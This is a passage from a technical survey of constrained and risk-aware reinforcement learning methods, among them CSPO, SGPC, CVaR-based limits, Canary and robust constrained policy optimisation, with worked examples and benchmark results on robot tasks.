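Belouadah and colleagues' own method, CSPO (2026), is the Lagrangian method described earlier that adds a correction when the cost is over the limit. The correction comes from a geometric question: what is the smallest change in the weights that would bring the cost back to the limit? For an excess $e$ and cost gradient $b$, the answer is $-(e/\|b\|^2)\,b$. CSPO aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of this change by subtracting a penalty from the objective:

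$$L_R(\theta)-\lambda\bigl(L_C(\theta)-d\bigr)-\frac{\alpha}{2\|b\|^2}\max\bigl(0,\,L_C(\theta)-d\bigr)^2.$$

The effective multiplier is then $\lambda+\alpha\max(0,\,L_C-d)/\|b\|^2$. The extra term is zero for feasible policies, so the first-order conditions for a solution are the same as in the original problem.

A small step is certain to reduce the cost if the excess is larger than the product of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients, divided by $\alpha$. This condition can be impossible to meet. In the fast-or-slow problem with $\alpha=0.85$, the excess would have to be above 7, but it can never exceed 0.7. Most of the reduction in cost must then come from the ordinary multiplier, because the correction does not grow with the scale of the reward.

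The nine-task comparison used five seeds, and CSPO's lead in navigation was often small. On the point robot's goal task, CSPO scored 23.8 against APPO's 23.1, and on the button task it scored 10.2 against 9.1 for the plain Lagrangian method. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. Belouadah and colleagues also measured how many training epochs the policy needed to return to the limit after a violation. On the humanoid, the policy needed 2.3 epochs where the cost gradient was small and 6.2 where it was large, a slower recovery that they regard as useful caution.

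The best $\alpha$ depends on the task, so the proposed default is the cost's excess over the limit divided by the limit, capped at 1. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 30 would have $\alpha=0.2$.

### Learning from old data

All the methods described so far discard their data after each update. Off-policy methods keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so they usually need far fewer interactions. They rely on learned estimates of the action-values $Q_R$ and $Q_C$, so errors in these estimates directly affect the policy. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a "safety-guiding" constraint to two such methods, SAC and TD3, each with a learned multiplier.

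For each state in a batch, the algorithm takes the policy's action $a$ and tries small random changes to it. It selects the change $\Delta a$ that minimises

$$0.1\,\|\Delta a\|_1+\max\bigl(0,\;Q_C(s,a+\Delta a)-\hat g-d\bigr),$$

where making no change is always an option and $\hat g$ corrects the cost estimate. The policy's loss then gains a term $\mu\,\|\bar a-a\|_1$, which pulls its action towards the safer target $\bar a=a+\Delta a$. The full loss is an equal mix of the usual Lagrangian loss and one that evaluates reward and cost at $\bar a$ and includes this pull. All of this happens in training, and the agent still acts with its unmodified policy.

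The multiplier $\mu$ rises whenever the algorithm finds a safer target. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, it does not fall while the policy is safe, so the pull toward safety returns at full strength as soon as the policy leaves the predicted safe region.

The added constraint is stricter than the original limit because it compares $d$ with the future cost of individual actions instead of the average over runs. In the fast-or-slow problem, going fast has a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.3. If going slow is among the candidate changes, the constraint pulls the policy away from going fast altogether, even though the best policy goes fast 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the original optimum remains optimal only if it satisfies the new constraint.

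SGPC was tested on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds and 100 evaluation runs per seed. The table shows some of the results for SAC, with reward followed by cost in each cell.

| Task | Lagrangian | PID | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,331, 22.1 | 1,618, 27.9 | 2,886, 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 3,322, 195.3 | 2,521, 3.0 | 2,658, 0.0 |
| Walker, speed limit | 921, 27.1 | 1,608, 17.1 | 2,831, 1.5 |
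| Point, goals | 20.6, 21.3 | 26.2, 26.5 | 25.6, 12.6 |
| Point, buttons | 32.6, 26.9 | 33.2, 22.0 | 29.4, 14.4 |

Both SGPC versions had average costs within the limit on all eight tasks, usually far below it. They also met limits of 15 and 5 on the four tasks tested. At a limit of 5, the TD3 Lagrangian method had a cost of 390 on the hopper, compared with 0.5 for the SGPC version.

Liu and colleagues also compared SGPC with CPO at an equal number of interactions. CPO scored only 7.1 on the point robot's goal task, but it had just 3 million steps, and they note its results were still improving on several tasks. SGPC is also sensitive to the number of candidate changes. With 16 candidates, SAC with SGPC had a cost of 4.0 on the hopper, but with 64 it had a cost of 41.9, well over the limit.

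### Do any of these methods avoid estimating costs?

Later methods have not repaired CPO's update. FOCOPS leaves the sampling error in place. PCPO projects onto an estimated limit, and feasible constraint policy optimisation penalises an estimated excess. C-TRPO's trust region contains only policies *predicted* to be safe.

The earlier example of a robot that enters either a harmless or a risky area shows how much this matters. Suppose the old policy enters the risky area in one run in 1,000 and works fast there 1% of the time. The new policy enters it in 20% of runs and always works fast. With $\gamma=0.995$ and a limit of 10, the predicted cost is 0.6 and the true cost is 39.8. The average KL divergence is 0.0090. With $\beta=1$ and costs scaled by $1-\gamma$, as in Milosevic and colleagues' definitions, C-TRPO's barrier adds 0.0001. The total is below 0.01, so a trust region of that size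 allows the step, although it takes the true cost to about four times the limit. The advantages in this example are exact, so more data from the old policy would not help.

Methods with a running multiplier, such as FOCOPS and CSPO, can at least respond to the higher cost, but only after the unsafe runs that reveal it. FOCOPS's results in navigation show that this feedback does not ensure a feasible final policy. SGPC instead uses measured costs to compute a correction $\hat g$, the difference between the average predicted cost in a batch and the average cost measured in recent runs. Liu and colleagues call it a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time. The correction shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it cannot fix a network that underestimates the danger of one particular action.

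The replay buffer may help more with rare dangers. It holds a million steps, so the cost network can keep learning from a collision long after it happened, though the agent must have the collision first.

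## Can an agent within its average cost limit still cause rare disasters?

An average cost limit permits rare disasters, even if the algorithm estimates every cost perfectly. Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every run, while policy B has no cost in 99% of runs and a cost of 1,000 in the other 1%. Both have an expected cost of 10. Under a limit of 10, CPO treats them as equally safe and ranks them only by reward.

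Trained agents can behave much like policy B. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran three trained CPO policies 100 times each on the point robot's goal task in Safety-Gymnasium. The average cost was 19, within the limit of 25, but the worst 10% of runs averaged 139. Those runs produced almost three-quarters of the total cost, and the other 90% averaged less than 6. Other algorithms had the same problem. In all nine combinations of algorithm and navigation task in this comparison, the worst 10% of runs averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

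### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures from finance describe the expensive end, or tail, of the cost distribution. Let $C$ be the cost return of a run and $\varepsilon$ a small probability chosen by the designer. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost level that runs exceed with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon=\min\{\eta : P(C>\eta)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

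The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it is also the solution of a minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\bigr]\right\}.$$

The VaR is a value of $\eta$ that minimises the formula, so the CVaR equals the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst runs. For policy B at the 5% level, $\eta=0$ gives $10/0.05=200$, while $\eta=100$ gives $100+9/0.05=280$. The CVaR is 200, because the worst 5% of runs are the 1% with a cost of 1,000 and another 4% with no cost.

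A third policy, C, shows what both measures can miss.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 in every run | 1,000 in 1% of runs | 200 in 5% of runs |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| CVaR at 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 200 |

By VaR at the 5% level, policy B is safer than policy A, and it would still be safer if its disasters cost a million instead of a thousand. CVaR does depend on how bad the disasters are, but it is an average, so B and C have the same CVaR at the 5% level even though B's worst runs cost five times as much as C's.

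Because the CVaR is never below the VaR or the average, keeping it within $d$ also keeps the average within $d$ and ensures that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs exceed $d$. If costs cannot be negative, the CVaR is at most $J_C/\varepsilon$, so the original CPO can enforce a CVaR limit of $d$ by limiting the average to $\varepsilon d$. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, the average limit would be 0.5. This excludes policy B, but it also excludes policy A, whose cost never exceeds 10. Methods that constrain the tail directly are designed to avoid excluding policies like A.

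### Turning the tail into a constraint

The VaR limit $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon\le d$ is equivalent to a limit on a probability, $P(C>d)\le\varepsilon$. To express this in a CMDP, the designer can replace the cost with an indicator that is 1 if a run's total cost exceeds $d$ and 0 otherwise. The indicator's expected value is the probability of exceeding $d$, so CPO can enforce the constraint with the indicator as its cost and $\varepsilon$ as its limit.

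For a CVaR limit, the algorithm treats $\eta$ as one more variable and requires

$$\eta+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\bigr]\le d.$$

The CVaR is the minimum of the left side over $\eta$, so it is within the limit if at least one value of $\eta$ satisfies this inequality.

Both constraints depend on the total cost of a run, which the environment's state usually does not reveal. Suppose the limit is 25 and taking a shortcut adds 10. The shortcut is acceptable if the agent has accumulated a cost of 5, but not if it has accumulated 20. An agent that observes only its position cannot tell these situations apart. The usual remedy is to add the accumulated cost to the state.

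*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms for both constraints. In one CVaR version, the agent starts each run with an allowance of $\eta$, subtracts costs as they occur, and at the end receives a penalty proportional to any excess over the allowance. With $\eta$ and the multiplier fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

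The method uses a continually updated multiplier in place of CPO's trust region. It adjusts $\eta$ fastest, raising it when more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs have costs above $\eta$ and lowering it when fewer do. The policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, but convergence does not limit the cost during training.

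The algorithms were tested on a purchasing problem in which the price doubles or halves at random and the buyer must decide when to accept it. The buyer aims to pay as little as possible on average while keeping the VaR or CVaR at 5% at or below 3.

| Actor-critic method | Average cost | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| VaR limit | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
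| CVaR limit | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

The agent with the VaR limit met its constraint, but its worst 5% of runs had higher costs than the worst 5% for the agent with no limit. The CVaR limit reduced both tail measures and raised the average cost by about 20%.

### Assuming a bell curve

Estimating a CVaR from sampled runs is slow, because only the worst few contribute. If costs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, there is a shortcut:

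$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\mu+k_\varepsilon\sigma,\qquad k_\varepsilon=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The factor $k_\varepsilon$ is 1.75 at the 10% level, 2.06 at 5% and 2.67 at 1%.

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) used this formula in worst-case soft actor-critic, an extension of the off-policy method SAC. One network estimates the mean future cost of each action and another estimates its variance. A safety weight, which works like a multiplier, adapts to the resulting CVaR. The method differs from CPO in both the quantity it limits and its update, which has no trust region. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, gives the formula without the inverse in $\Phi^{-1}$. An implementation that copied this version would use a factor of 6.97 at 5% instead of 2.06.

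Cost distributions with rare disasters do not look like bell curves. Policy B has a standard deviation of 99.5, so the formula gives a CVaR of 215 at the 5% level, close to the true 200. At the 1% level it gives 275, but the true value is 1,000. In a later paper, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian version may underestimate costs. They also test an alternative that learns the distribution's quantiles and leads to more conservative behaviour.

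*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) argues that the thin tail of its Gaussian assumption is not very restrictive, because a collision can do only a bounded amount of harm. But Policy B's harm is also bounded, at 1,000, and the formula still misses most of it. The paper also argues that the calculation must be fast, because its algorithm needs a CVaR for every data point in every update.

A learned tail estimate can also be wrong. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that worst-case soft actor-critic sets its multiplier from the network's own risk estimate, so the penalty stays too small if the network underestimates the tail early in training. According to Tetteh and Fleming, the Langevin method instead adjusts its multiplier using the CVaR of measured runs. An agent that overestimates danger, on the other hand, may never discover safe ways to earn more reward. *Optimistic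 Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore gives the agent a separate policy for collecting data, which uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost.

### A CVaR limit in the trust region

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, put the Gaussian formula into CPO's update. A third value network learns the expected square of the future cost. With $L_S$ as the surrogate for the squared cost return, the cost constraint becomes

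$$L_C(\pi)+k_\varepsilon\sqrt{L_S(\pi)-L_C(\pi)^2}\;\le\;d.$$

The rest follows CPO closely, except that the recovery step lowers the estimated CVaR instead of the average cost. Kim and Oh also prove an upper bound on the Gaussian CVaR of the new policy. As in CPO, the practical update drops the bound's divergence term.

This simplification causes more error than it does in CPO. CPO's surrogate matches the true cost in both value and slope at the old policy, but $L_S$ matches only in value, because it omits the interaction between an action and the costs incurred before it. Suppose every run starts with an unavoidable cost of 10, and in half of runs the agent then takes an action that adds a cost of 1. If a new policy takes that action in only 40% of runs, the true variance falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24, but the surrogates give 2.24, so the safer policy appears riskier.

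The method nevertheless did well in Kim and Oh's experiments, where earlier costs may have mattered less. On Safety Gym's goal task, the limit on the CVaR at 12.5% was 0.025 violations per step. The point robot averaged 0.003 and had a CVaR of 0.017, compared with 0.020 and 0.058 under CPO, which limits the average. The method also met the CVaR limit with a car and a four-legged robot, and it had the highest score with all three robots. The score is the reward divided by one plus the number of violations.

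They then transferred policies from a simulator to a real wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. In ten runs per method, their policy never hit an obstacle and earned a reward of 12.5. CPO's policy crashed four times and earned 3.2. Worst-case soft actor-critic had no violations but earned −0.6.

These results are encouraging, but Kim and Oh calculated the reported CVaRs with the same Gaussian formula, so errors in the Gaussian assumption would not show up in the tables. The real-robot test does not depend on the formula, but ten runs without a crash are weak evidence about rare events, because a policy that crashes in a quarter of its runs would still have a 6% chance of the same result.

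### A budget for every run

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for a stricter requirement, that the total cost stay within the limit with probability 1. Policies B and C would both fail this at any limit below their worst run. The method adds the remaining share of the cost budget to the state. Without discounting, it starts at $z_0=1$ and follows

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d}.$$

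Once $z_t$ is negative, the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. This penalty replaces the separate constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. Applying this method to CPO removes the cost surrogate and leaves TRPO with a different state and reward.

In practice, the penalty has to be finite, which brings back some of the difficulty of choosing a weight. If a risky action adds 10 to the reward and breaks the limit in 1% of runs, a total penalty of 500 lowers the average return by only 5, so the agent accepts the risk. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to deter it.

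Sootla and colleagues report that their approach can outperform the leading alternatives when meeting the constraint is especially important. Tetteh and Fleming had less success with a version of it on the point robot's goal task. They tried four combinations of budget and penalty, with one training seed each, and none brought the average of the worst 10% of runs within the limit. Including the budget in the state lets the agent see how much more cost it can incur, but doesn't help it find a route that avoids the hazards.

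### How Canary limits the probability of a breach

Canary is the extension of CPO that Tangri and Calliess developed to limit the probability of a high cost. Like Kim and Oh's method, it uses only the mean and variance of the cost, but it does not assume a bell curve. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite mean and variance:

$$P(C-\mu\ge x)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+x^2}\qquad\text{for } x>0.$$

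Setting $x=d-\mu$ gives an upper bound on the probability that a run exceeds the limit. Requiring the bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ and rearranging gives the Cantelli constraint,

$$B(\pi)=\left(\frac1\varepsilon-1\right)\sigma^2-(d-\mu)^2\le0.$$

The average must also stay within $d$. Without this second condition, a policy that always costs 20 would pass under a limit of 10, because its variance is zero and the distance to the limit enters as a square. Together the two conditions amount to

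$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\le d.$$

At $\varepsilon=2\%$ the square root is 7, so the average has to be seven standard deviations below the limit, compared with only 2.42 under the Gaussian CVaR formula. The larger margin is necessary if only the distribution's mean and standard deviation are known. For policy B, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 1% on the probability of a cost of 1,000 or more, which is exactly the true probability.

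CPO's machinery needs each constrained quantity as a sum of per-step costs, and the variance is not one. Tangri and Calliess therefore split the squared total cost into steps. Without discounting,

$$C^2=\sum_t\bigl(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\bigr),$$

where $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$. If a run has costs of 3 and then 4, the terms are 9 and $16+2\times3\times4=40$, which add up to $49=7^2$. With $y_t$ in the state, the bracket is an ordinary cost with its own value network and surrogate. The accumulated cost also supplies the interaction that Kim and Oh's surrogate leaves out.

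The update is then

$$\max_\pi L_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_B(\pi)\le0,\quad L_C(\pi)\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

After linearisation, this is CPO's problem with two cost constraints instead of one. A formula gives the solution for each combination of active constraints, and Canary picks the best valid one. If no step in the trust region can bring the predicted average within the limit, Canary only reduces the average. If some steps can meet that limit but none can also meet the Cantelli constraint, Canary reduces $B$ as far as possible while keeping the predicted average within the limit.

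Canary's worst-case guarantee extends the original CPO bound, including the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and becomes looser as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Tangri and Calliess tested the method with undiscounted costs, which make this factor infinite, so the guarantee does not cover their experiments.

### Why estimates become noisy

As the permitted probability shrinks, fewer runs provide information about the tail. An indicator cost is non-zero only in runs that exceed the limit, so if a run exceeds it with probability $p$, a batch of $N$ runs contains about $pN$ non-zero costs. A CVaR estimate uses the worst $\varepsilon N$ runs. With 1,000 runs, either method gets its information about the tail from about 20 runs when $p$ and $\varepsilon$ are 2%, and from about one run when they are 0.1%.

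Tangri and Calliess measure noise by the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Under some regularity assumptions, it grows as

$$\frac{1}{pN}\ \text{(indicator)},\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\ \text{(CVaR)},\qquad \frac{1}{fN}\ \text{(Cantelli)},$$

where $f$ is the share of runs with any cost at all. The same rates apply to the gradients. If almost every run has some cost, $f$ is close to 1 and the Cantelli estimate does not become noisier as the threshold tightens. Measurements on a small grid task fit this pattern. The relative variance rose for the indicator and CVaR constraints as $\varepsilon$ fell, but stayed flat for Canary's.

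The advantage disappears when most runs have no cost, as with policy B. A batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no disaster. When that happens, the estimated mean and variance are both zero, and Canary treats the policy as perfectly safe. Canary is useful when the size of ordinary costs gives some indication of how large they could become, as with energy use.

### The test with a 2% threshold

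Tangri and Calliess trained each method with 30 seeds on three tasks, allowing at most 2% of runs to exceed the cost limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs with a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot navigates around hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with icy tiles. The CPO baseline uses the indicator cost, so it limits the probability of a breach rather than the expected cost, and the results don't show how often the original CPO would exceed the limit. CVaR-CPO (Zhang and co-authors, 2025) is a trust-region method that learns the distribution of costs and limits its CVaR.

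Each cell shows the share of runs over the limit in the second half of training, the share of seeds for which that share was 2% or less, and the reward.

| Task | Canary | CPO with indicator cost | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 3.8%, 0%, 123 |
| PointGoal | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 |
| IcyLake | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |

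Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its rate fluctuated least. It was clearly the most reliable method on EcoAnt and IcyLake. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the threshold for as many seeds as Canary and earned more reward on average, though its rewards varied widely. A fourth constrained method, PPO with a CVaR penalty, met the threshold for 47% of seeds on PointGoal and almost never on the other tasks, although it was the only method whose settings the authors tuned by search.

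This reliability reduced Canary's reward. On EcoAnt, Canary earned 40% of CPO's reward, and its violation rate was a tenth of the permitted 2%. CPO's violation rate was 3%. Part of the difference arises because the two methods settle at different violation rates when given the same threshold. A stricter threshold might have brought CPO within the limit with a smaller loss of reward than Canary's. Comparing the methods at equal violation rates would show which earns more reward for the same risk.

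No seed satisfied Canary's own constraint on EcoAnt or PointGoal. The typical policy's average cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7. Most of these policies still met the 2% threshold because their cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case that Cantelli's inequality allows. But they were much more extreme than a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which would have underestimated the probability of a breach by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt and 30,000 on PointGoal.

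### Can the agent afford a safe tail?

A stricter constraint excludes some policies, so some loss of reward is inevitable, and it can be large. In an advertising simulation, Chow and colleagues required an average of at least 0.12 discounted clicks per user in the worst 5% of cases. Their two methods met this requirement, but the average over all users fell from 0.40 to 0.29 with one and from 0.58 to 0.25 with the other.

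On some tasks, stricter constraints reduce the reward without making the worst runs safe. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the point robot's goal task, including the budget state and two methods based on CVaR. As the constraints tightened, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of runs still had an average cost above about 130, over five times the limit. Most settings had only one training seed, but two of the approaches failed in the same way on a second task.

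Results were much better on tasks with speed limits. A method with a CVaR penalty kept the worst 10% of runs within the limit for every seed on three of four robots. On the half-cheetah it scored 2,868 with no violations. Versions that penalised only the average cost were tested on two robots, and their worst runs were also safe. The same was true of Lagrangian methods with a lower limit on the average, though that comparison used a single seed. Lowering the ordinary limit is therefore worth trying before adopting a more complicated risk measure.

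Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. A robot with a speed limit can run a little slower, but a robot among scattered hazards may have no reliable way to reach its goals safely. The evidence doesn't settle this, because at least one method controlled the tail on each speed task and none did on any navigation task. They also varied the number of hazards, using one seed. With one, four and eight hazards, the CVaR at 10% was 41, 82 and 177, all above the limit of 25, while the reward stayed near 27.

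### How many runs, and how small a risk?

Measuring rare, very bad outcomes takes many runs. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated runs per update for the purchasing algorithms that learn from whole runs, and a million for advertising. Robots in the real world cannot collect that much data. Even in simulation, Achiam and colleagues had only about 50 full-length runs per update for their humanoid, and a batch of that size has a 61% chance of missing a disaster that happens in 1% of runs. Evaluation has the same problem, because in a test of 100 runs, the average of the worst 10% uses only ten runs and the average of the worst 1% uses only one.

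The designer also has to choose $\varepsilon$, and this choice can change whether a policy passes. With a limit of 150, policy B passes a CVaR test at the 10% level, where its CVaR is 100, but fails at the 5% level, where its CVaR is 200. The studies here used levels from 2% to 12.5%, mostly without tying them to a particular application.

One way to choose an acceptable risk per run is to start from how many runs the agent will make in use. A 2% risk of a breach per run gives a 64% chance of at least one breach over 50 independent runs. To keep the chance of any breach in 10,000 runs below 1%, the risk per run has to be about one in a million or lower. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes about three million test runs without a breach.

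## Does the limit hold when deployment differs from training?

Designers usually train and test agents in simulators, so test runs are good evidence only if the simulator behaves like the environment where the agent will work. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across ice or a longer route that is always safe. In the simulator, the robot slips on 4% of crossings and each slip has a cost of 100, so always taking the shortcut has an expected cost of 4. This policy satisfies a CPO limit of 5. If the robot slips on 8% of crossings on real ice, the expected cost is 8, which exceeds the limit. CPO cannot detect this because all its data come from the simulator.

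To stay within the limit at both slip rates, the robot can take the shortcut in at most 62.5% of runs, since $0.625\times8=5$. If the shortcut earns 6 more reward than the long route, the robot earns 2.25 less per run on average than if it always took the shortcut. It loses this reward even if the simulator was right, in which case its average cost is only 2.5, half the limit.

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, saw the same effect in simulated robots. They trained agents to meet a cost limit and then altered the simulation, for example by changing the length of a pole the agent had to balance. As the alterations grew, the agents earned less reward and exceeded the limit by more.

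### Uncertainty sets

A robust constrained MDP replaces the single environment with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, a collection of possible dynamics. The policy must meet the cost limit under all of them, and its reward counts as the lowest that it earns under any of them:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}J_R(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_C(\pi,p)\le d.$$

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes worst-case learning as a game in which one player chooses the policy to raise the return and the other chooses the dynamics to lower it.

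Most methods assume that the set is rectangular, which means that the dynamics for each state and action can vary independently of the others. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that this makes it possible to adapt the standard algorithms for MDPs. For example, the worst-case cost of a policy satisfies

$$V_C(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_C(s')\Bigr],$$

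so the algorithm can find the worst next-state probabilities for one state and action at a time.

A rectangular set can include environments that could never occur. Suppose a robot must cross two icy bends, and each slip costs 100. An east wind makes the slip chance 8% at the first bend and 4% at the second, and a west wind reverses these chances. The expected cost is 12 in either wind, but a rectangular set also allows 8% at both bends, for an expected cost of 16. Grand-Clément also covers sets that link the uncertainty in different states, which can exclude such combinations.

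The worst environment for reward may differ from the worst one for cost. A weak motor lowers a running robot's reward, while a strong one makes it more likely to break a speed limit. Both worst cases can also change with the policy. If a gust can push a robot left or right, the worse direction is the one the policy handles less well, and training may change which one that is. A robust method therefore has to search for worst-case dynamics separately for reward and cost, and repeat both searches as the policy changes.

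### The first robust methods

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, added worst-case dynamics to a Lagrangian method. Their algorithm simulates each run with unfavourable dynamics from the uncertainty set, then updates the policy and the multiplier as usual. They use the same dynamics for reward and cost, reasoning that both come from the same environment in reality. The designer chooses whether these dynamics are the worst for reward or for cost, so the other is not protected against its own worst case. They tested the algorithm only on a stock-ordering problem, and reported returns but not constraint costs.

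Mankowitz and colleagues train their agent in the normal simulator, but also compute where each action would have led in three altered versions. The value networks then learn from the lowest future reward and the highest future cost among these outcomes. On six tasks with alterations not used in training, this reduced the average excess over the limit from 0.18 to 0.10 with one base algorithm and from 0.19 to 0.10 with another. Reward also rose, from 673 to 734 and from 599 to 752. Using the worst case for reward alone hardly changed the excess. The remaining excess is still roughly as large as the limits listed in the main text, which are about 0.1.

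Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that these two methods are heuristics that may not improve the policy. One of their reasons is that Russel and colleagues' gradient ignores how the worst-case dynamics change with the policy. This omission is often harmless, because if a single environment is clearly the worst, the change has no first-order effect on the worst-case return (Danskin's theorem), and the gradient is correct with the dynamics held fixed. The more serious faults are that Russel and colleagues use one environment for two different worst cases, and that Mankowitz and colleagues collect their data in the normal simulator, where the agent may rarely visit the states that matter in the worst-case environment.

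Wang and colleagues propose a robust primal-dual algorithm that alternately updates the policy and the multiplier, using the gradients of both worst-case returns. They prove that it converges to a policy that meets the limit throughout the uncertainty set, and that no small change to that policy would improve the penalised objective. The policy may not be the best one, and as with other Lagrangian methods, policies can exceed the limit during training.

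### Robust constrained policy optimisation

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, wanted a guarantee for every update, as in CPO, but under worst-case dynamics. Their method, robust constrained policy optimisation, starts from a robust version of the performance difference bound. Let $p'$ be the dynamics in which the new policy $\pi'$ earns the least reward. The old policy's worst-case return cannot be higher than its return under $p'$, so

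$$\min_pJ_R(\pi',p)-\min_pJ_R(\pi,p)\;\ge\;J_R(\pi',p')-J_R(\pi,p').$$

The right side compares two policies in one environment, so the ordinary bound applies to it.

Because $p'$ depends on the new policy, which the algorithm has not found yet, the algorithm uses the old policy's worst-case dynamics instead. CPO already evaluates a new policy at the states that the old policy visits, and the robust version also evaluates it under those dynamics.

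The table compares one update of each method.

| Stage | CPO | Robust constrained policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the dynamics | Uses the training environment | Searches the set for the dynamics with the lowest reward and, separately, the highest cost |
| Collect runs | In one environment | In both worst-case environments |
| Estimate the inputs | $g$, $H$, $b$ and $c$ from the same runs | $g$ and $H$ from the worst environment for reward, $b$ and $c$ from the worst one for cost |
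| Improve the policy | Maximises reward within the cost limit and the trust region | Takes a TRPO step, then projects onto the worst-case cost limit |
| If the policy is too far over the limit | Takes a recovery step that ignores reward | Uses the same two steps |

To find the worst-case dynamics, the algorithm repeatedly changes the transition probabilities slightly in the harmful direction. If they leave the uncertainty set, it moves them back to the nearest point inside. For problems with many discrete states, Sun and colleagues suggest reweighting the simulator's probabilities $p_0$:

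$$p(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;p_0(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta^T\phi(s')}{\lambda_{s,a}}\right),$$

where $\phi(s')$ is a list of features of the next state, and the search adjusts $\eta$ and $\lambda$. For continuous states, they suggest a mixture of bell curves. Either way, the algorithm has to collect runs under the dynamics it finds, so it needs a simulator with adjustable dynamics.

With the usual linear and quadratic approximations, the weight update has the same formula as in PCPO, the projection method, with KL divergence as the distance, but the inputs are different. In the two-weight example, suppose the policy is 0.05 below the limit in the simulator but 0.1 above it in the worst environment, and the gradients are the same in both. CPO takes the step $(0.05, 0.194)$, which raises the worst-case cost further above the limit. The robust step is $(-0.1, 0.141)$, which removes the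 worst-case excess and still raises the reward by 0.041.

The paper requires a "utility" to stay above a threshold and defines $b$ as the gradient of that utility, but its update formula is correct only if $b$ is the gradient of a cost. Code that follows the printed definition would push an unsafe policy further over the limit. The projection condition also omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, as PCPO's does.

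### What the robust bound is worth

If the old policy meets the limit throughout the set, Sun and colleagues prove that the new one satisfies

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_C(\pi_{k+1},p)\;\le\;d+\epsilon+\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{3\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

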